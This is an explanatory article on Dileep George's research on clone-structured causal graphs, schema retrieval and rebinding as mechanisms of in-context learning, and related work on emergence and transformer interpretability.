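# Dileep George's research at Google DeepMind on schemas and in-context learning, 2022 to 2026

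## The model George brought from Vicarious to DeepMind

Dileep George, an engineer and neuroscience researcher, has spent some twenty years trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the breadth of human intelligence, from theories of how the brain works. He worked on this at Google DeepMind from 2022 until early 2026. His group's main claim about language models concerned in-context learning, a trained sequence model's ability to do a new task from instructions or examples in its prompt, without further training. In *Schema-learning and rebinding as mechanisms of in-context learning and emergence*, Swaminathan, Dedieu and colleagues (2023) argued that a model can do this by retrieving a learned template, or schema, that fits the prompt and attaching the prompt's symbols to the template's slots. They demonstrated the process in a small model that a person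 can inspect, the clone-structured causal graph (CSCG), and conjectured that large language models do something similar. George and his colleagues had already developed the CSCG at Vicarious, his previous company, to explain how animals learn maps.

### Numenta, Vicarious and the 2022 split

George co-founded his first company, Numenta, while he was a doctoral student at Stanford. His co-founders, Jeff Hawkins and Donna Dubinsky, had founded the handheld-computer makers Palm and Handspring. Singer (2005), in *Palm/Handspring Creators Venture Into The Brain*, reported Numenta's launch in March 2005 and described its product as a computer memory system modelled on the neocortex, the part of the brain involved in reasoning and perception. George and D. Scott Phoenix founded Vicarious in 2010, according to the World Economic Forum's *Dileep George* page.

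Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought Vicarious in 2022, but accounts differ on who acquired what. Vicarious's website lists only Intrinsic, Alphabet's robotics software company, as the buyer. The newsletter Import AI (2022) named Google as the buyer and called the arrangement slightly strange because it split the lab. In the clearest account, Intrinsic announced that Phoenix, then Vicarious's chief executive, would join it with a team of engineers, roboticists and business staff, while "a smaller team" would go to DeepMind's research group with George, the chief technology officer. According to George's personal site, too, the robotics business merged with Intrinsic and the research team joined DeepMind. So the research programme moved more or less intact, without the commercial operation.

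That programme rested on an argument about learning from little data. *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* (George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli, 2020) started from the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no single learning algorithm is efficient on every problem. A fast learner therefore owes its speed to assumptions it already makes about the world. People learn from a handful of examples, so the human brain must embody a good set of assumptions, and engineers could look for them there, above all in the neocortex and the hippocampus (a structure involved in memory and navigation). Because many of the brain's features are accidents of biology, the paper proposed a filter called triangulation. A feature is worth copying if it matches some regularity in the physical world and also makes learning or inference more efficient in a computational model.

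They wanted those models to be probabilistic. A probabilistic model of a scene can be used to answer many different questions, such as what an object is, what lies behind it, and how it would look if it were moved, whereas a neural network is typically limited to the question it was trained on. They expected the eventual solution to be a hybrid, with neural networks speeding up learning and inference.

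### Perceptual aliasing and clones

The CSCG began as a way to handle perceptual aliasing, in which different places or contexts produce the same observation. Any navigating animal faces this problem. Two patches of bare floor in the same room can look identical, so the animal can't tell where it is from what it sees at one moment. Aliasing is also common in language. The word "bank" is spelled the same in "river bank" and "bank robber", but what is likely to come next depends on which meaning is intended.

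A model that tracks only the current observation fails here. Suppose it is trained on two equally frequent sequences, A–C–E and B–C–D, and counts how often each letter follows each other letter. After C, it will give E and D equal odds regardless of what came before, so it will rate A–C–D, which never occurred, as likely as A–C–E. The remedy is to split C into two copies, one that follows A and leads to E, and another that follows B and leads to D. These copies are called clones. They are latent states (hidden variables that a model infers to explain what it observes) that produce the same observation but represent different contexts.

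Cloning came from dynamic Markov coding, an earlier data-compression method that splits states one at a time as it goes and can end up with far too many of them. Dedieu, Gothoskar and colleagues (2019) instead built the clones into a hidden Markov model (HMM) in *Learning higher-order sequential structure with cloned HMMs*, written at Vicarious with George as last author. In an HMM, a hidden sequence of states produces the observations. Each state depends only on the state before it, and each observation depends only on the current state. Dedieu and colleagues gave every symbol a fixed set of clones at the start and used training to determine which clone should serve which context.

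The CSCG adds actions, such as a step north or a step east. (George's group originally called it a clone-structured *cognitive* graph.) Two tables define it. The transition tensor, T, holds the probability of moving from one latent state to another given an action:

$$T_{ijk} = P(z_n = k \mid z_{n-1} = j,\; a_{n-1} = i)$$

The emission matrix, E, records which observation each latent state produces:

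$$E_{ij} = P(x_n = j \mid z_n = i)$$

Each row of E contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros, because a clone always produces the same observation. The probability of a whole sequence of observations, given the actions taken, is then

$$P(x_1,\ldots,x_N \mid a_1,\ldots,a_{N-1}) = \sum_{z_1,\ldots,z_N} P(z_1)\,P(x_1 \mid z_1)\prod_{n=2}^{N} P(z_n \mid z_{n-1},a_{n-1})\,P(x_n \mid z_n)$$

The formula gives the probability of a sequence of observations by summing over all possible routes through the latent states. Each route contributes the product of the probabilities of its steps, multiplied at each point by 1 if the state produces the observed symbol and by 0 if it doesn't. Any route that passes through a wrong state therefore contributes nothing, so only the clones of the observed symbols count. In the example above, the split C gives A–C–E a probability of one half and A–C–D a probability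 of zero, whereas a single C gives each a probability of one quarter.

A graph can also represent T, with dots for latent states and arrows for likely transitions. When the model is well trained on a room, its graph looks like the room's floor plan. For text, the observations are tokens (words or pieces of words), and the only action is to move on to the next token.

### Training, and why E stays fixed

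Expectation-maximization (EM) starts from a random T and fits it to the data by alternating two steps. The first step sweeps forwards and backwards through the sequence to compute how probable each clone and each transition is at every moment, given the whole sequence. The second step adds up those expected transitions and rescales them into a new T. The Vicarious researchers often added a small constant, the pseudocount, to every transition count so that unfamiliar sequences would not have zero probability.

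EM can settle on a poor solution that no small change improves. An ordinary HMM is especially prone to this because it has to learn T and E together, and early in training no state stands for anything in particular. With E fixed, every state already has an observation attached, and the algorithm only has to sort contexts among clones. A cloned HMM also needs much less computation. For a sequence of length N, computation grows as H²N for an ordinary HMM with H states, and as M²N for a cloned HMM with M clones per symbol. With 100 symbols and 20 clones each, each time step takes 400 operations instead of four million. However, a cloned model needs more states to express what a given HMM can.

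To test how much fixing E helps in practice, Dedieu and colleagues used artificial sequences in which one symbol guarantees another several steps later, with random symbols in between. They scored models in bits per symbol, where lower is better. With a gap of five steps, the cloned model reached 0.502, close to the theoretical best of 0.500, while an ordinary HMM reached 0.657. With a gap of eight steps, standard EM left the cloned model at 0.556, the same score as the ordinary HMM. Only an online version of EM, which updates T after each batch of data, brought the cloned model down to 0.446, where the best possible was 0.444. They did not train the ordinary HMM with online EM, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of a fixed E from that of the better training schedule.

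On real text, the cloned model had the best score on seven of eight English data sets and beat an LSTM, the standard recurrent neural network of the time, on all eight. The tests were small, with at most 750,000 characters of training text, reduced to letters and spaces. Dedieu and colleagues were surprised by the result and suspected that the LSTMs needed more data. These tests are little guide to how such a model would perform at the scale of a modern language model.

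### Maps, stitched rooms and a reusable schema

*Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps* (George, Rikhye and colleagues, 2021) reported the fullest demonstration of the model, a year before Vicarious was sold to Alphabet. Simulated experiments carried out at Vicarious tested whether a CSCG could form a cognitive map from aliased observations alone. A cognitive map is an internal representation of how places or concepts connect that can be used for planning.

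In the first experiment, an agent wandered at random for 50,000 steps through a room with 48 locations and only four colours. The CSCG received the sequence of colours and actions, without coordinates or any information that rooms are two-dimensional. It recovered the layout, using exactly 48 distinct states by the end of training. It also recovered the layout of a 6 × 8 room that was blank except near the walls, but in a 9 × 11 version it could not distinguish some of the middle squares. When it received colours without actions, it only partly recovered the layout.

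A second experiment tested transitive inference, the ability to relate things never experienced together. Two rooms shared a 3 × 3 patch in their corners, and the agent explored each room separately. The first room also contained a decoy, a patch identical to the shared one. After training on both walks, the CSCG had joined the rooms at the shared patch and kept the decoy as a separate place in the first room. It could then plan routes from one room into the other, though no training walk had crossed between them.

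The third experiment matters most for the later work on language. George and colleagues trained a CSCG on one room, then placed the agent in a second room with the same layout but different observations. They kept T fixed, wiped E, and relearned E with EM. After 20 observations along the edge of the new room, the model could plan the shortest way back to the start through squares the agent had never visited, and when the researchers blocked that path, it found another. It could not predict what the agent would see on the way. After a random walk that visited every location at least once, the model had learned the new room completely.

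George and colleagues were already calling the reused graph a schema before the move to DeepMind. Their work also included a basic form of rebinding, the group's later name for reattaching a schema to new observations. But the test was easy, because the second room had exactly the same layout as the first and the researchers gave the model the right schema. The model never had to choose from many schemas, as it would when reading an unfamiliar prompt.

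The 2021 paper also proposed a theory of the hippocampus. When rats run along a stretch of corridor shared by two routes, some hippocampal cells fire only if the animal is about to turn left, and others only if it is about to turn right. A CSCG trained on the same routes assigned separate clones to that stretch, and their activity followed the same pattern. The resemblance is suggestive but does not establish that the hippocampus runs anything like EM, and George and colleagues presented the idea as a strong hypothesis.

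### Transformers and the puzzle of in-context learning

By the time George reached DeepMind, a very different kind of sequence model, the transformer, dominated the field. A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens in layers. At each position, an attention mechanism weighs the other tokens available to it (in models such as GPT-3, the earlier ones) and mixes information from them into the representation of the current token. The basic training task is to predict the next token. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the network's weights, which are its numerical parameters, to make the token that actually came next more probable.

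Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained a transformer called GPT-3 this way, with 175 billion weights, and found that it could pick up tasks from its prompt. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it answered 64.3% correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one worked example and 71.2% with many. Its weights were the same in all three conditions. The paper appeared five months before George and his co-authors at Vicarious complained that AI needed new, laboriously prepared data for each task. GPT-3, a plain neural network with no cortical circuitry in its design, could already do some of what they thought would require brain-like assumptions.

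Nobody had trained GPT-3 explicitly to learn from examples, and the prompts that brought out this ability hardly resemble ordinary writing. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave the example of a prompt that lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3's top answer was "Polish". A biography might go from a name to a nationality, but rarely from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so it was unclear why training on ordinary text would prepare a model for such prompts. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 was learning new tasks from the prompt or recognising tasks from its training.

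Xie and colleagues favoured recognition. They supposed that each training document has a hidden concept behind it, such as the format of a biography, which a model must infer to predict the text well. Given a prompt, the model weighs the possible concepts by how well they fit:

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept})$$

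As examples accumulate, the model gives more weight to the concept they share and answers accordingly. Xie and colleagues proved that, for training data generated by a mixture of hidden Markov models (HMMs), this can work even when the prompt looks unlike that data.

Other researchers proposed that the transformer performs something like a training step inside its own computation, or that it relies on attention circuits that copy earlier patterns. In 2023 Swaminathan and colleagues still called the mechanisms "somewhat mysterious". Some of this has since become clearer. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argued that adapting to context follows predictably from next-token training and needs no exotic explanation. Their argument is more about why the ability appears than about which circuits produce it.

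Xie and colleagues' proof also assumes that the right concept was among those in training, and that this concept already gives every token in the prompt some chance of appearing. The proof therefore doesn't cover a familiar task applied to symbols that the model has never seen in that role. Similarly, a CSCG whose E could not change would have failed in the second room, which had the old layout but new colours.

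## 2023: in-context learning explained as schema retrieval and rebinding

### Finding the right schema

At Vicarious, George's group had supplied the right schema when the model reused a map. Their first step at DeepMind, in February 2023, was to have the model select the schema itself. In *Graph schemas as abstractions for transfer learning, inference, and planning*, Guntupalli, Vasudeva Raju and colleagues (2023) again held T fixed and relearned E. They also recorded which latent states are clones of one another. Each group of clones forms a slot, and all the clones in a slot must take the same observation. The agent chooses among stored schemas by walking around, fitting a new E to each T, and keeping the schema that makes its observations most probable.

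This worked in six simulated 3D rooms after the researchers changed the colours and lighting. The agent picked the right layout every time, usually within 1,000 steps and always within 2,000, whereas learning a room from scratch took about 50,000. In a set of 2D rooms of varying size, the agent needed at most 95 steps to find the right schema with slots, but up to 255 when each clone could take its own observation.

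One comparison used the Memory and Planning Game, an existing test of rapid adaptation. An agent moves around a 4 × 4 grid with a different symbol on each square and earns a reward each time it reaches a goal symbol. The symbols change places after every episode of 100 steps, but the grid stays the same. The CSCG learned the grid in 9 episodes. The baseline, a reinforcement-learning agent called the Episodic Planning Network, needed more than 10 million episodes to reach its best performance. After this training, the two earned similar rewards.

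The CSCG had an advantage in this comparison because Guntupalli and colleagues wrote its exploration routine and its rule for when to collect a reward by hand. Once the agent knew the grid, it followed a fixed loop (up three times, then right) that visits every square. It earned 26.4 rewards per episode with this loop and 17.3 with random exploration.

In a second test, One-Shot StreetLearn, the agent had to navigate city neighbourhoods using street images. The neighbourhood changed in every episode, so the CSCG learned each map from scratch and the test didn't measure schema reuse. The CSCG earned 21.7 rewards per episode, compared with the network's 28.7. It took the shortest possible routes after exploring, so the shortfall came from its exploration. The result is still evidence that a CSCG learns maps quickly.

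### From rooms to prompts

Four months later the group applied the same idea to language. The 2023 paper by Swaminathan and colleagues, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, treats a prompt much like a short walk through an unfamiliar room. It explains in-context learning by three mechanisms.

Training first builds templates. A CSCG trained on many examples of list reversal forms a path through its latent states that runs through a list forward and then in reverse. The model then retrieves a template using the prompt, whose tokens make some regions of the graph more probable than others. Retrieval doesn't require an exact match with the training text. If "bread and butter" and "milk and honey" pass through the same clone of "and", the model also gives some probability to "bread and honey", which never appeared in training. Finally, rebinding attaches the prompt's unfamiliar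 symbols to the template's slots.

In the room experiments, the agent relearned all of E. That would be a poor way to read a prompt, in which most words keep their usual roles. Swaminathan and colleagues therefore designed a fast rebinding algorithm that changes E only where the prompt contradicts a confident prediction. For each position in the prompt, the model uses all the other tokens, before and after, to predict the token there, with a small pseudocount added to E. One of three things then happens:

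- If the actual token's probability is above a threshold, the matching latent states become anchors and keep their bindings.
- If a different token's probability is above the threshold, the actual token is a surprise. The clones of the expected token become candidates for rebinding, unless they are anchors elsewhere in the prompt.
- If no token's probability is above the threshold, nothing changes at that position.

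The algorithm then runs EM on the candidates alone, with T fixed:

$$E_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{n:(i,n)\in R} \mathbf{1}[x_n = j]\,\gamma_i(n)}{\sum_{n:(i,n)\in R} \gamma_i(n)}$$

Here R is the set of candidate states with their positions, and γᵢ(n) is the probability that the model is in state i at position n. A state's new binding to a symbol is the share of the state's expected visits at which that symbol appeared.

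### List reversal by hand

Suppose a CSCG has learned from "reverse the list / [ A B C ] [ C B A ]". Each letter has two clones, one for the input list and one for the output. Call them A₁ and A₂, and so on. T then leads through the states in this order:

[ → A₁ → B₁ → C₁ → ] → [ → C₂ → B₂ → A₂ → ]

Now the prompt is "reverse the list / [ P Q R ]". The model predicts the instruction, the slash and the brackets correctly, so these are anchors that fix its place on the path. Between the brackets, it predicts A, B and C, but the prompt contains P, Q and R. At P, the model is almost certainly in state A₁, so the formula binds A₁ to P. It likewise binds B₁ to Q and C₁ to R.

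The prompt stops before the output list, so it contains no direct evidence about A₂, B₂ and C₂. If the algorithm changed only the three input clones, the model would continue along the path and print [ C B A ]. But A₁ and A₂ belong to the same slot and must share a symbol, so A₂ also takes P. Likewise, B₂ takes Q and C₂ takes R. The model then follows the same path and prints [ R Q P ]. The slot works like a variable in a computer program, so a new value applies everywhere the slot is used.

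Without an instruction the task is harder, because the model needs to know the schema to fill its slots but needs the filled slots to identify the schema. Swaminathan and colleagues called this a "chicken-and-egg problem". Their algorithm first uses the anchors to narrow down the possible schemas. Given the example [ P Q R ] [ R Q P ], the brackets rule out any schema that returns a single item, leaving reversal and two rotations of the list. The algorithm then fills the slots of all three and checks which filling is consistent.

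For example, if each schema has its own slots, each slot under reversal receives the same symbol in the input and the output, so every symbol has probability 1. Under a forward rotation, learned as [ A B C ] [ C A B ], the A slot receives P in the input and Q in the output, and the B slot receives Q and then P. EM can only split each slot's probability evenly between the two symbols. Four of the six symbols then have probability 1/2, so the whole example has probability (1/2)⁴, or 1/16, making it 16 times more likely under reversal.

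### GINC and the Bayesian account

Swaminathan and colleagues first tested retrieval without rebinding, on a data set that Xie and colleagues had built to test their theory of hidden concepts. In that theory, the weight of a wrong concept θ, relative to the right concept θ*, after n examples is

$$\exp\big(n\, r_n(\theta)\big), \qquad r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\log\frac{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta)}{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta^*)}$$

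If the wrong concept explains the examples less well, r is negative and the weight shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. Xie and colleagues proved that this happens when the information in each example exceeds the error caused by the unnatural transitions between examples.

Their data set, GINC, contains about 10 million tokens of artificial text from five hidden concepts, each a hidden Markov model. All five share one vocabulary, so a single token doesn't identify the concept. A test prompt strings together up to 64 complete examples, and the model must predict the last token of one more. When the prompt contained 64 examples of ten tokens each, a CSCG with 50 clones per token was right 98% of the time, and one with 10 clones per token was right 69% of the time. The larger model's graph had separated into five clusters, one for each concept.

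In the same setting, Xie and colleagues had reached 96% to 99% with LSTMs, depending on the vocabulary size, and 60% to 98% with transformers. They suggested that LSTMs did better because they resemble hidden Markov models. A CSCG is a hidden Markov model, so GINC suits it particularly well.

Adding complete examples to the prompt also helped very little. With ten-token examples, the larger CSCG scored 97.5% with no complete examples and 97.8% with 64, so the unfinished example was enough to identify the concept. With three-token examples, accuracy fell from 53% with none to 45% with one. Swaminathan and colleagues suspected that the unnatural format of the prompts caused this drop. GINC is therefore a good test of whether a model can recognise a familiar context, but it hardly tested this model's ability to learn from examples.

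The CSCG failed on prompts from five new concepts, as the transformers and LSTMs had. It is unclear whether rebinding would help, because it changes symbols but not T, and a new concept in GINC has new transitions. Xie and colleagues had suggested that a model might handle some new concepts if it learned operations such as copying and reordering separately from the content. The next experiment tested a roughly similar ability.

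### Familiar algorithms, unfamiliar symbols

For this test, Swaminathan and colleagues built a data set called LIALT (Language Instructed Algorithm Learning Tasks). It covers 13 algorithms, such as reversing a list, repeating each item or transposing a matrix. Nine work on lists and four on small matrices. Each algorithm has five differently worded instructions, and each instruction comes with 20 demonstrations of ten worked examples each. The list items are random pairs of capital letters.

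There were two test sets of 100 prompts each, and both used symbols that were absent from training. In one, the prompt gave an instruction and an input. In the other, it gave a single worked example and then a new input, so the model had to work out the algorithm as well. The researchers varied the model's capacity through the overallocation ratio, which sets how many clones a token gets for each distinct context in which it occurs. These are the accuracies after one round of EM:

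| Overallocation ratio | Prompts with an instruction | Prompts with an example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Running EM to the end changed the best scores only slightly, to 0.89 and 0.93. The best model's weakest task was rolling the columns of a matrix, where it scored 0.17 with an instruction and 0.50 with an example. These task scores are rough because each task had only about eight prompts. Some failures came from faulty retrieval. In one case, the model responded to "flip the list" by retrieving the circuit for repeating each item, so it turned S E J into S S E E J J. The researchers thought the slash might be responsible, because it separates instructions from examples and examples from one another.

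The results show that a CSCG can apply a stored procedure to new symbols after one example, but they are weaker evidence that it learned a compact rule. At a ratio of 1, a token already has one clone for every context it occurred in, so the best model had enough clones to store each training context separately. It may have worked partly from stored examples whose symbols it could replace.

Xie and colleagues' proof does not cover such symbols, which have zero probability under every concept. Smoothing removes the zeros but gives a new symbol about the same tiny probability under every concept, so these factors cancel in the formula. The new symbols therefore provide no evidence about which algorithm the prompt shows. Swaminathan and colleagues observed this directly before rebinding, when a prompt showing a rotation and one showing a reversal produced the same distribution over latent states.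 After one round of EM, the model distinguished the two prompts.

This objection applies to one version of the Bayesian account, in which each concept has fixed emissions. A broader version could treat the schema and its bindings together as the hidden variable to infer, and EM is itself a method of statistical inference. In their conference slides, Swaminathan and colleagues described the earlier theory as a special case that needs no rebinding. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) later extended the Bayesian approach from toy settings to large language models.

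The last experiment was a "dax test" in ordinary English. In this kind of test, named after a nonsense word from studies of children, a learner meets a new word once and must then use it. Swaminathan and colleagues trained a CSCG on a large English data set and gave it five sentences that each contained an unknown word. After reading about life on "other terras", the model filled in a blank to produce "seven other terras also go around the sun". It had bound "terras" to the clones of "planets". The five sentences are illustrations, and the paper reports no score or failure rate. Each new word replaced a word the model already knew, so the model did not have to learn a new meaning. Under the update rule as written, the clones of "planets" also stop producing "planets" once they are bound to "terras".

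### Was it emergence?

The paper also proposes an explanation for the emergence mentioned in its title. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it, smaller ones don't, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Swaminathan and colleagues proposed that more data supplies more templates, and that extra capacity helps training find the complicated ones. Their evidence is that accuracy rose with the overallocation ratio. They did not vary the amount of training data, so they tested only the claim about capacity.

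The results give some support to the idea that spare capacity helps EM avoid poor solutions. At a ratio of 1, the CSCG had, in principle, enough clones to keep all its training contexts apart, yet it solved only about half the prompts. Tripling the clones raised accuracy to about 0.9. But the average scores rise fairly steadily, by 0.20, 0.34 and 0.35 on the instruction prompts as the ratio roughly triples each time. These four points show that accuracy depends on capacity, but not that it changes suddenly or unpredictably.

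Sudden changes can also be a product of the scoring. At the same conference, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, pointed out that many tests give credit only if an entire answer is correct. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets an answer of L tokens right with probability

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^{L}$$

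A smooth improvement in p can then look like a jump in accuracy. GPT-3 models seemed to acquire arithmetic abruptly as their size increased when only perfect answers counted, but the improvement was smooth when Schaeffer and colleagues instead counted the wrong tokens in the same answers. Small test sets exaggerate the jump, because a weak model's rare successes may not show up at all. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that some reported cases of emergence were artefacts, not that emergence never happens.

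The objection applies to much of LIALT. For a six-symbol answer, raising per-symbol accuracy from 90% to 98% raises whole-answer accuracy from 53% to 89%. This is almost exactly the change between ratios of 1 and 3 on the instruction prompts. The match is only suggestive, because the calculation assumes that errors are independent, and a CSCG that retrieves the wrong schema gets many symbols wrong at once.

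Answer length can't explain the jump in accuracy on some tasks. Returning the first item of a list takes a single symbol, yet accuracy was zero at the two lowest ratios and, at a ratio of 1, reached 0.89 with an instruction and 1.00 with an example. All-or-nothing scoring might still explain this jump, since the model prints the most probable symbol, and a small shift in the probabilities can change which symbol that is. The researchers could have checked by reporting the probability of the correct symbol, as they did for their predictions on GINC.

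Later work has found jumps in transformers that survive this check. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that performance on two exam-style benchmarks began to improve only once the training loss fell below a threshold, even on continuous measures. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed ten training runs at each of five model sizes. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply, at a point that varied from run to run. The rise came sooner on average in larger models, and some of the smaller ones never showed it. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all.

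These findings make real emergence more plausible in general, but they don't replace a test on the CSCG. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a claim holds up under different metrics, subsets of the data and prompts, and whether a mechanism explains it. The evidence from the CSCG is strongest on mechanism, since the best model's graph fell into 13 loosely connected clusters, one for each algorithm. But Swaminathan and colleagues mapped the full graph only at the highest ratio and tested one trained model at each capacity, so they did not show whether these circuits appear suddenly or form gradually.

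## 2024 to 2026: do transformers work this way?

A CSCG can learn in context by rebinding, but this doesn't establish that transformers do anything similar. Swaminathan and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that they do, but ran no experiment inside a transformer to test it. They based the conjecture on similarities between large language models and CSCGs. Both apply familiar tasks to unfamiliar symbols, and both do it better when they have more capacity.

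### The conjecture

Rebinding changes a CSCG's weights by rewriting part of E for each prompt. While a transformer processes a prompt, its weights stay the same and only its activations (the numbers it computes from the input) change.

According to the conjecture, a transformer's layers contain many templates, each a pattern of positions, content or both, and the model tries them at different points in the prompt. The combination that best predicts the prompt, token by token, determines which content passes through to the output. Attention does the rebinding, since it can select a token by its position as well as its content.

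To reverse [ P Q R ], a CSCG has to bind P to a slot. A transformer still has P available in the prompt, so its template would only need to direct attention to the last item of the input list, then the one before it, and so on. Swaminathan and colleagues called the difference between changing weights and changing activations "superficial", because one can unroll rebinding into a longer computation with fixed weights. Their argument establishes only that a transformer could work this way, not that it does.

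They also suggested that a model could do the reverse, keeping E and changing T. For instance, when a prompt redefines a known instruction, the model might connect that instruction to a different procedure. They left the details to future work.

### Gradient descent and copying

Two other accounts of the mechanism were already in circulation. One holds that a transformer carries out something like gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, while it processes the prompt. Suppose the prompt contains example pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), and a linear model with weights W₀ takes one step of gradient descent on its squared errors, with step size η. Its prediction for a new input x is then

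$$W_0x + \eta\sum_i (y_i - W_0x_i)\,(x_i^{\top}x)$$

The sum weights each example's error by how similar that example's input is to x. A simplified attention layer computes a sum of the same form, so attention can have the effect of a training step without changing the model's weights. Earlier work had found transformers doing this on linear problems, and Damai Dai and colleagues proposed that GPT models do it too.

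Swaminathan and colleagues objected that the gradient-descent account treats all content alike and doesn't separate a token's identity from its position. The rule for reversing a list depends on positions, so a function fitted only to the symbols P, Q and R would not help with S, E and J. The accounts also differ in how the model uses the prompt. Under gradient descent it builds a new function from the examples, whereas under rebinding it picks a stored procedure and fills in the symbols. The two could still be compatible, because EM also optimises something on the prompt, and a transformer might use a step like the one above to fill a template's slots.

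The other account relies on induction heads. Attention heads are attention units that work in parallel within a layer, and an induction head is one that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Catherine Olsson and colleagues proposed that these heads drive in-context learning. But literal copying fails when the task is to reverse a sequence. After [ P Q R ] [ R Q, the head finds the earlier Q and predicts R, when the answer is P. An induction head could be part of a rebinding mechanism if it matched tokens by their role in a pattern rather than by their identity.

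### A transformer that produces a map

In January 2024, George's group modified a transformer so that they could extract a CSCG-like graph from it, rather than searching existing language models for templates (Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues, *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning*). One reason was that CSCGs can need too much memory. A CSCG's transition tensor needs an entry for every pair of latent states, so 10,000 symbols with 50 clones each would require 250 billion entries per action.

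Their model adds a discrete bottleneck to an ordinary transformer. The transformer reads alternating observations and actions, and at each observation it produces a vector y that summarises the history so far. The bottleneck replaces y with the nearest of 1,000 learned code vectors, d₁ to d₁₀₀₀:

$$\phi(y) = \arg\min_{k} \lVert y - d_k \rVert^2$$

The small network that predicts the next observation receives only this code and the agent's next action. The code must therefore contain everything from the past that the prediction needs, much as a clone does in a CSCG.

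Predicting one step ahead turned out to be too easy. Two squares in different parts of a room can have identical neighbours, in which case the model can give them the same code and still predict perfectly. The map then contains a false shortcut between distant places. Dedieu and colleagues fixed this by making the model predict three observations ahead, given the actions but not the observations in between. (Predicting the next code also worked.)

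After training, the researchers counted how often each code led to every other code under each action, discarded the rare transitions, and treated the rest as a graph. The graph takes little memory because it records only transitions that occurred. They then used a standard shortest-path program to plan routes on it.

They tested the models in 15 × 20 rooms with four colours and a 4 × 4 patch that appeared twice. Each problem gave the agent a random walk and asked for a shorter route between two points on it, 300 steps apart. These are averages over ten rooms:

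| Model | Next observation predicted | Problems with a better path | Length relative to the shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 99.0% | 29.5% | 16.8 times |
| Bottleneck, one step ahead | 98.9% | 6.6% | 1.0 times |
| Bottleneck, three steps ahead | 99.1% | 99.6% | 1.0 times |

The plain transformer had neither a graph nor a path solver. The researchers had it predict the results of random walks and kept the walks that seemed to reach the target. It predicted 99% of observations in a room with four colours, which requires tracking its position in some form, so its poor planning score doesn't show that it lacks a map. The result does show that training a transformer can produce an accurate map in a form that other software can use.

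The last experiment came closest to in-context learning. Dedieu and colleagues fixed the layout of a 6 × 8 room, including which squares share a colour, and made new rooms by drawing four colours from a set of 30. They kept the number of training walks at 8,092 and varied the number of different rooms. On unseen colourings, the best bottleneck model's accuracy rose from 38% with 200 training rooms to 87% with 2,000 and 97% with 5,000. With 5,000 rooms, it also found better paths in 96% of problems. The plain transformer predicted just as well, but its paths were about 25 times too long.

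The 2023 paper proposed that more data supplies more templates, but it varied only the model's capacity. The results from the recoloured rooms fill this gap. The amount of training data stayed the same, so the differences in in-context learning came from the data's variety.

However, the researchers built part of the abstraction into the training targets. The models read the actual colours, numbered from 1 to 30, but had to predict each colour's rank among those seen so far. Once the agent had seen all four colours, the targets ran from 1 to 4 in every room. The models therefore never had to turn a slot back into a particular colour.

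A further test suggests that the model had not learned general slots. Dedieu and colleagues divided the room into its four same-coloured regions and restricted the training rooms so that the first region never had the lowest-ranked colour, the second never had the second-lowest, and so on. Accuracy was 98% in new rooms that followed this restriction, 57% when one region broke it, and 46% when all four did. A slot in a CSCG can take any symbol, so rebinding would not depend on which colour ranks each region had during training.

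The group also tried reserving a separate set of codes for each observation, as a CSCG reserves clones. They found no major benefit and expected this version to struggle in recoloured rooms, because new colours would activate different codes, so the model could not share structure between rooms.

### Slots and binding in language models

Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside trained networks, provides more direct evidence. If the conjecture is right, a language model should contain representations of a token's role that are independent of the token itself, and changing them should change the model's answer predictably. Yang, Campbell and colleagues found such representations in Llama3-70B, an open language model with 70 billion weights (*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2025).

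Their prompts used two rules, ABA (as in "cat dog cat") and ABB (as in "dog cat cat"). Each prompt contained two complete examples made of random tokens, followed by the first two tokens of a third. The model completed 95% of the patterns correctly.

Yang and colleagues used activation patching to locate the computation. This method copies an activation from one run of a model into another. The third token in both examples above is "cat", but it plays role A in one and role B in the other. Copying a head's output between the two runs should change nothing if the head represents only the token, but should switch the model to the other rule's answer if the head represents the role.

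The analysis identified three groups of attention heads. Heads in early layers convert tokens into roles by comparing them with other tokens in the same example. Heads in middle layers predict which role comes next, and heads in later layers retrieve the token that fills that role. A CSCG goes through similar stages when it infers a latent state, follows T to the next one and uses E to produce a symbol. As the researchers disabled the highest-scoring heads of any group, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. Disabling the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers had the same effect only when they disabled almost all of them.

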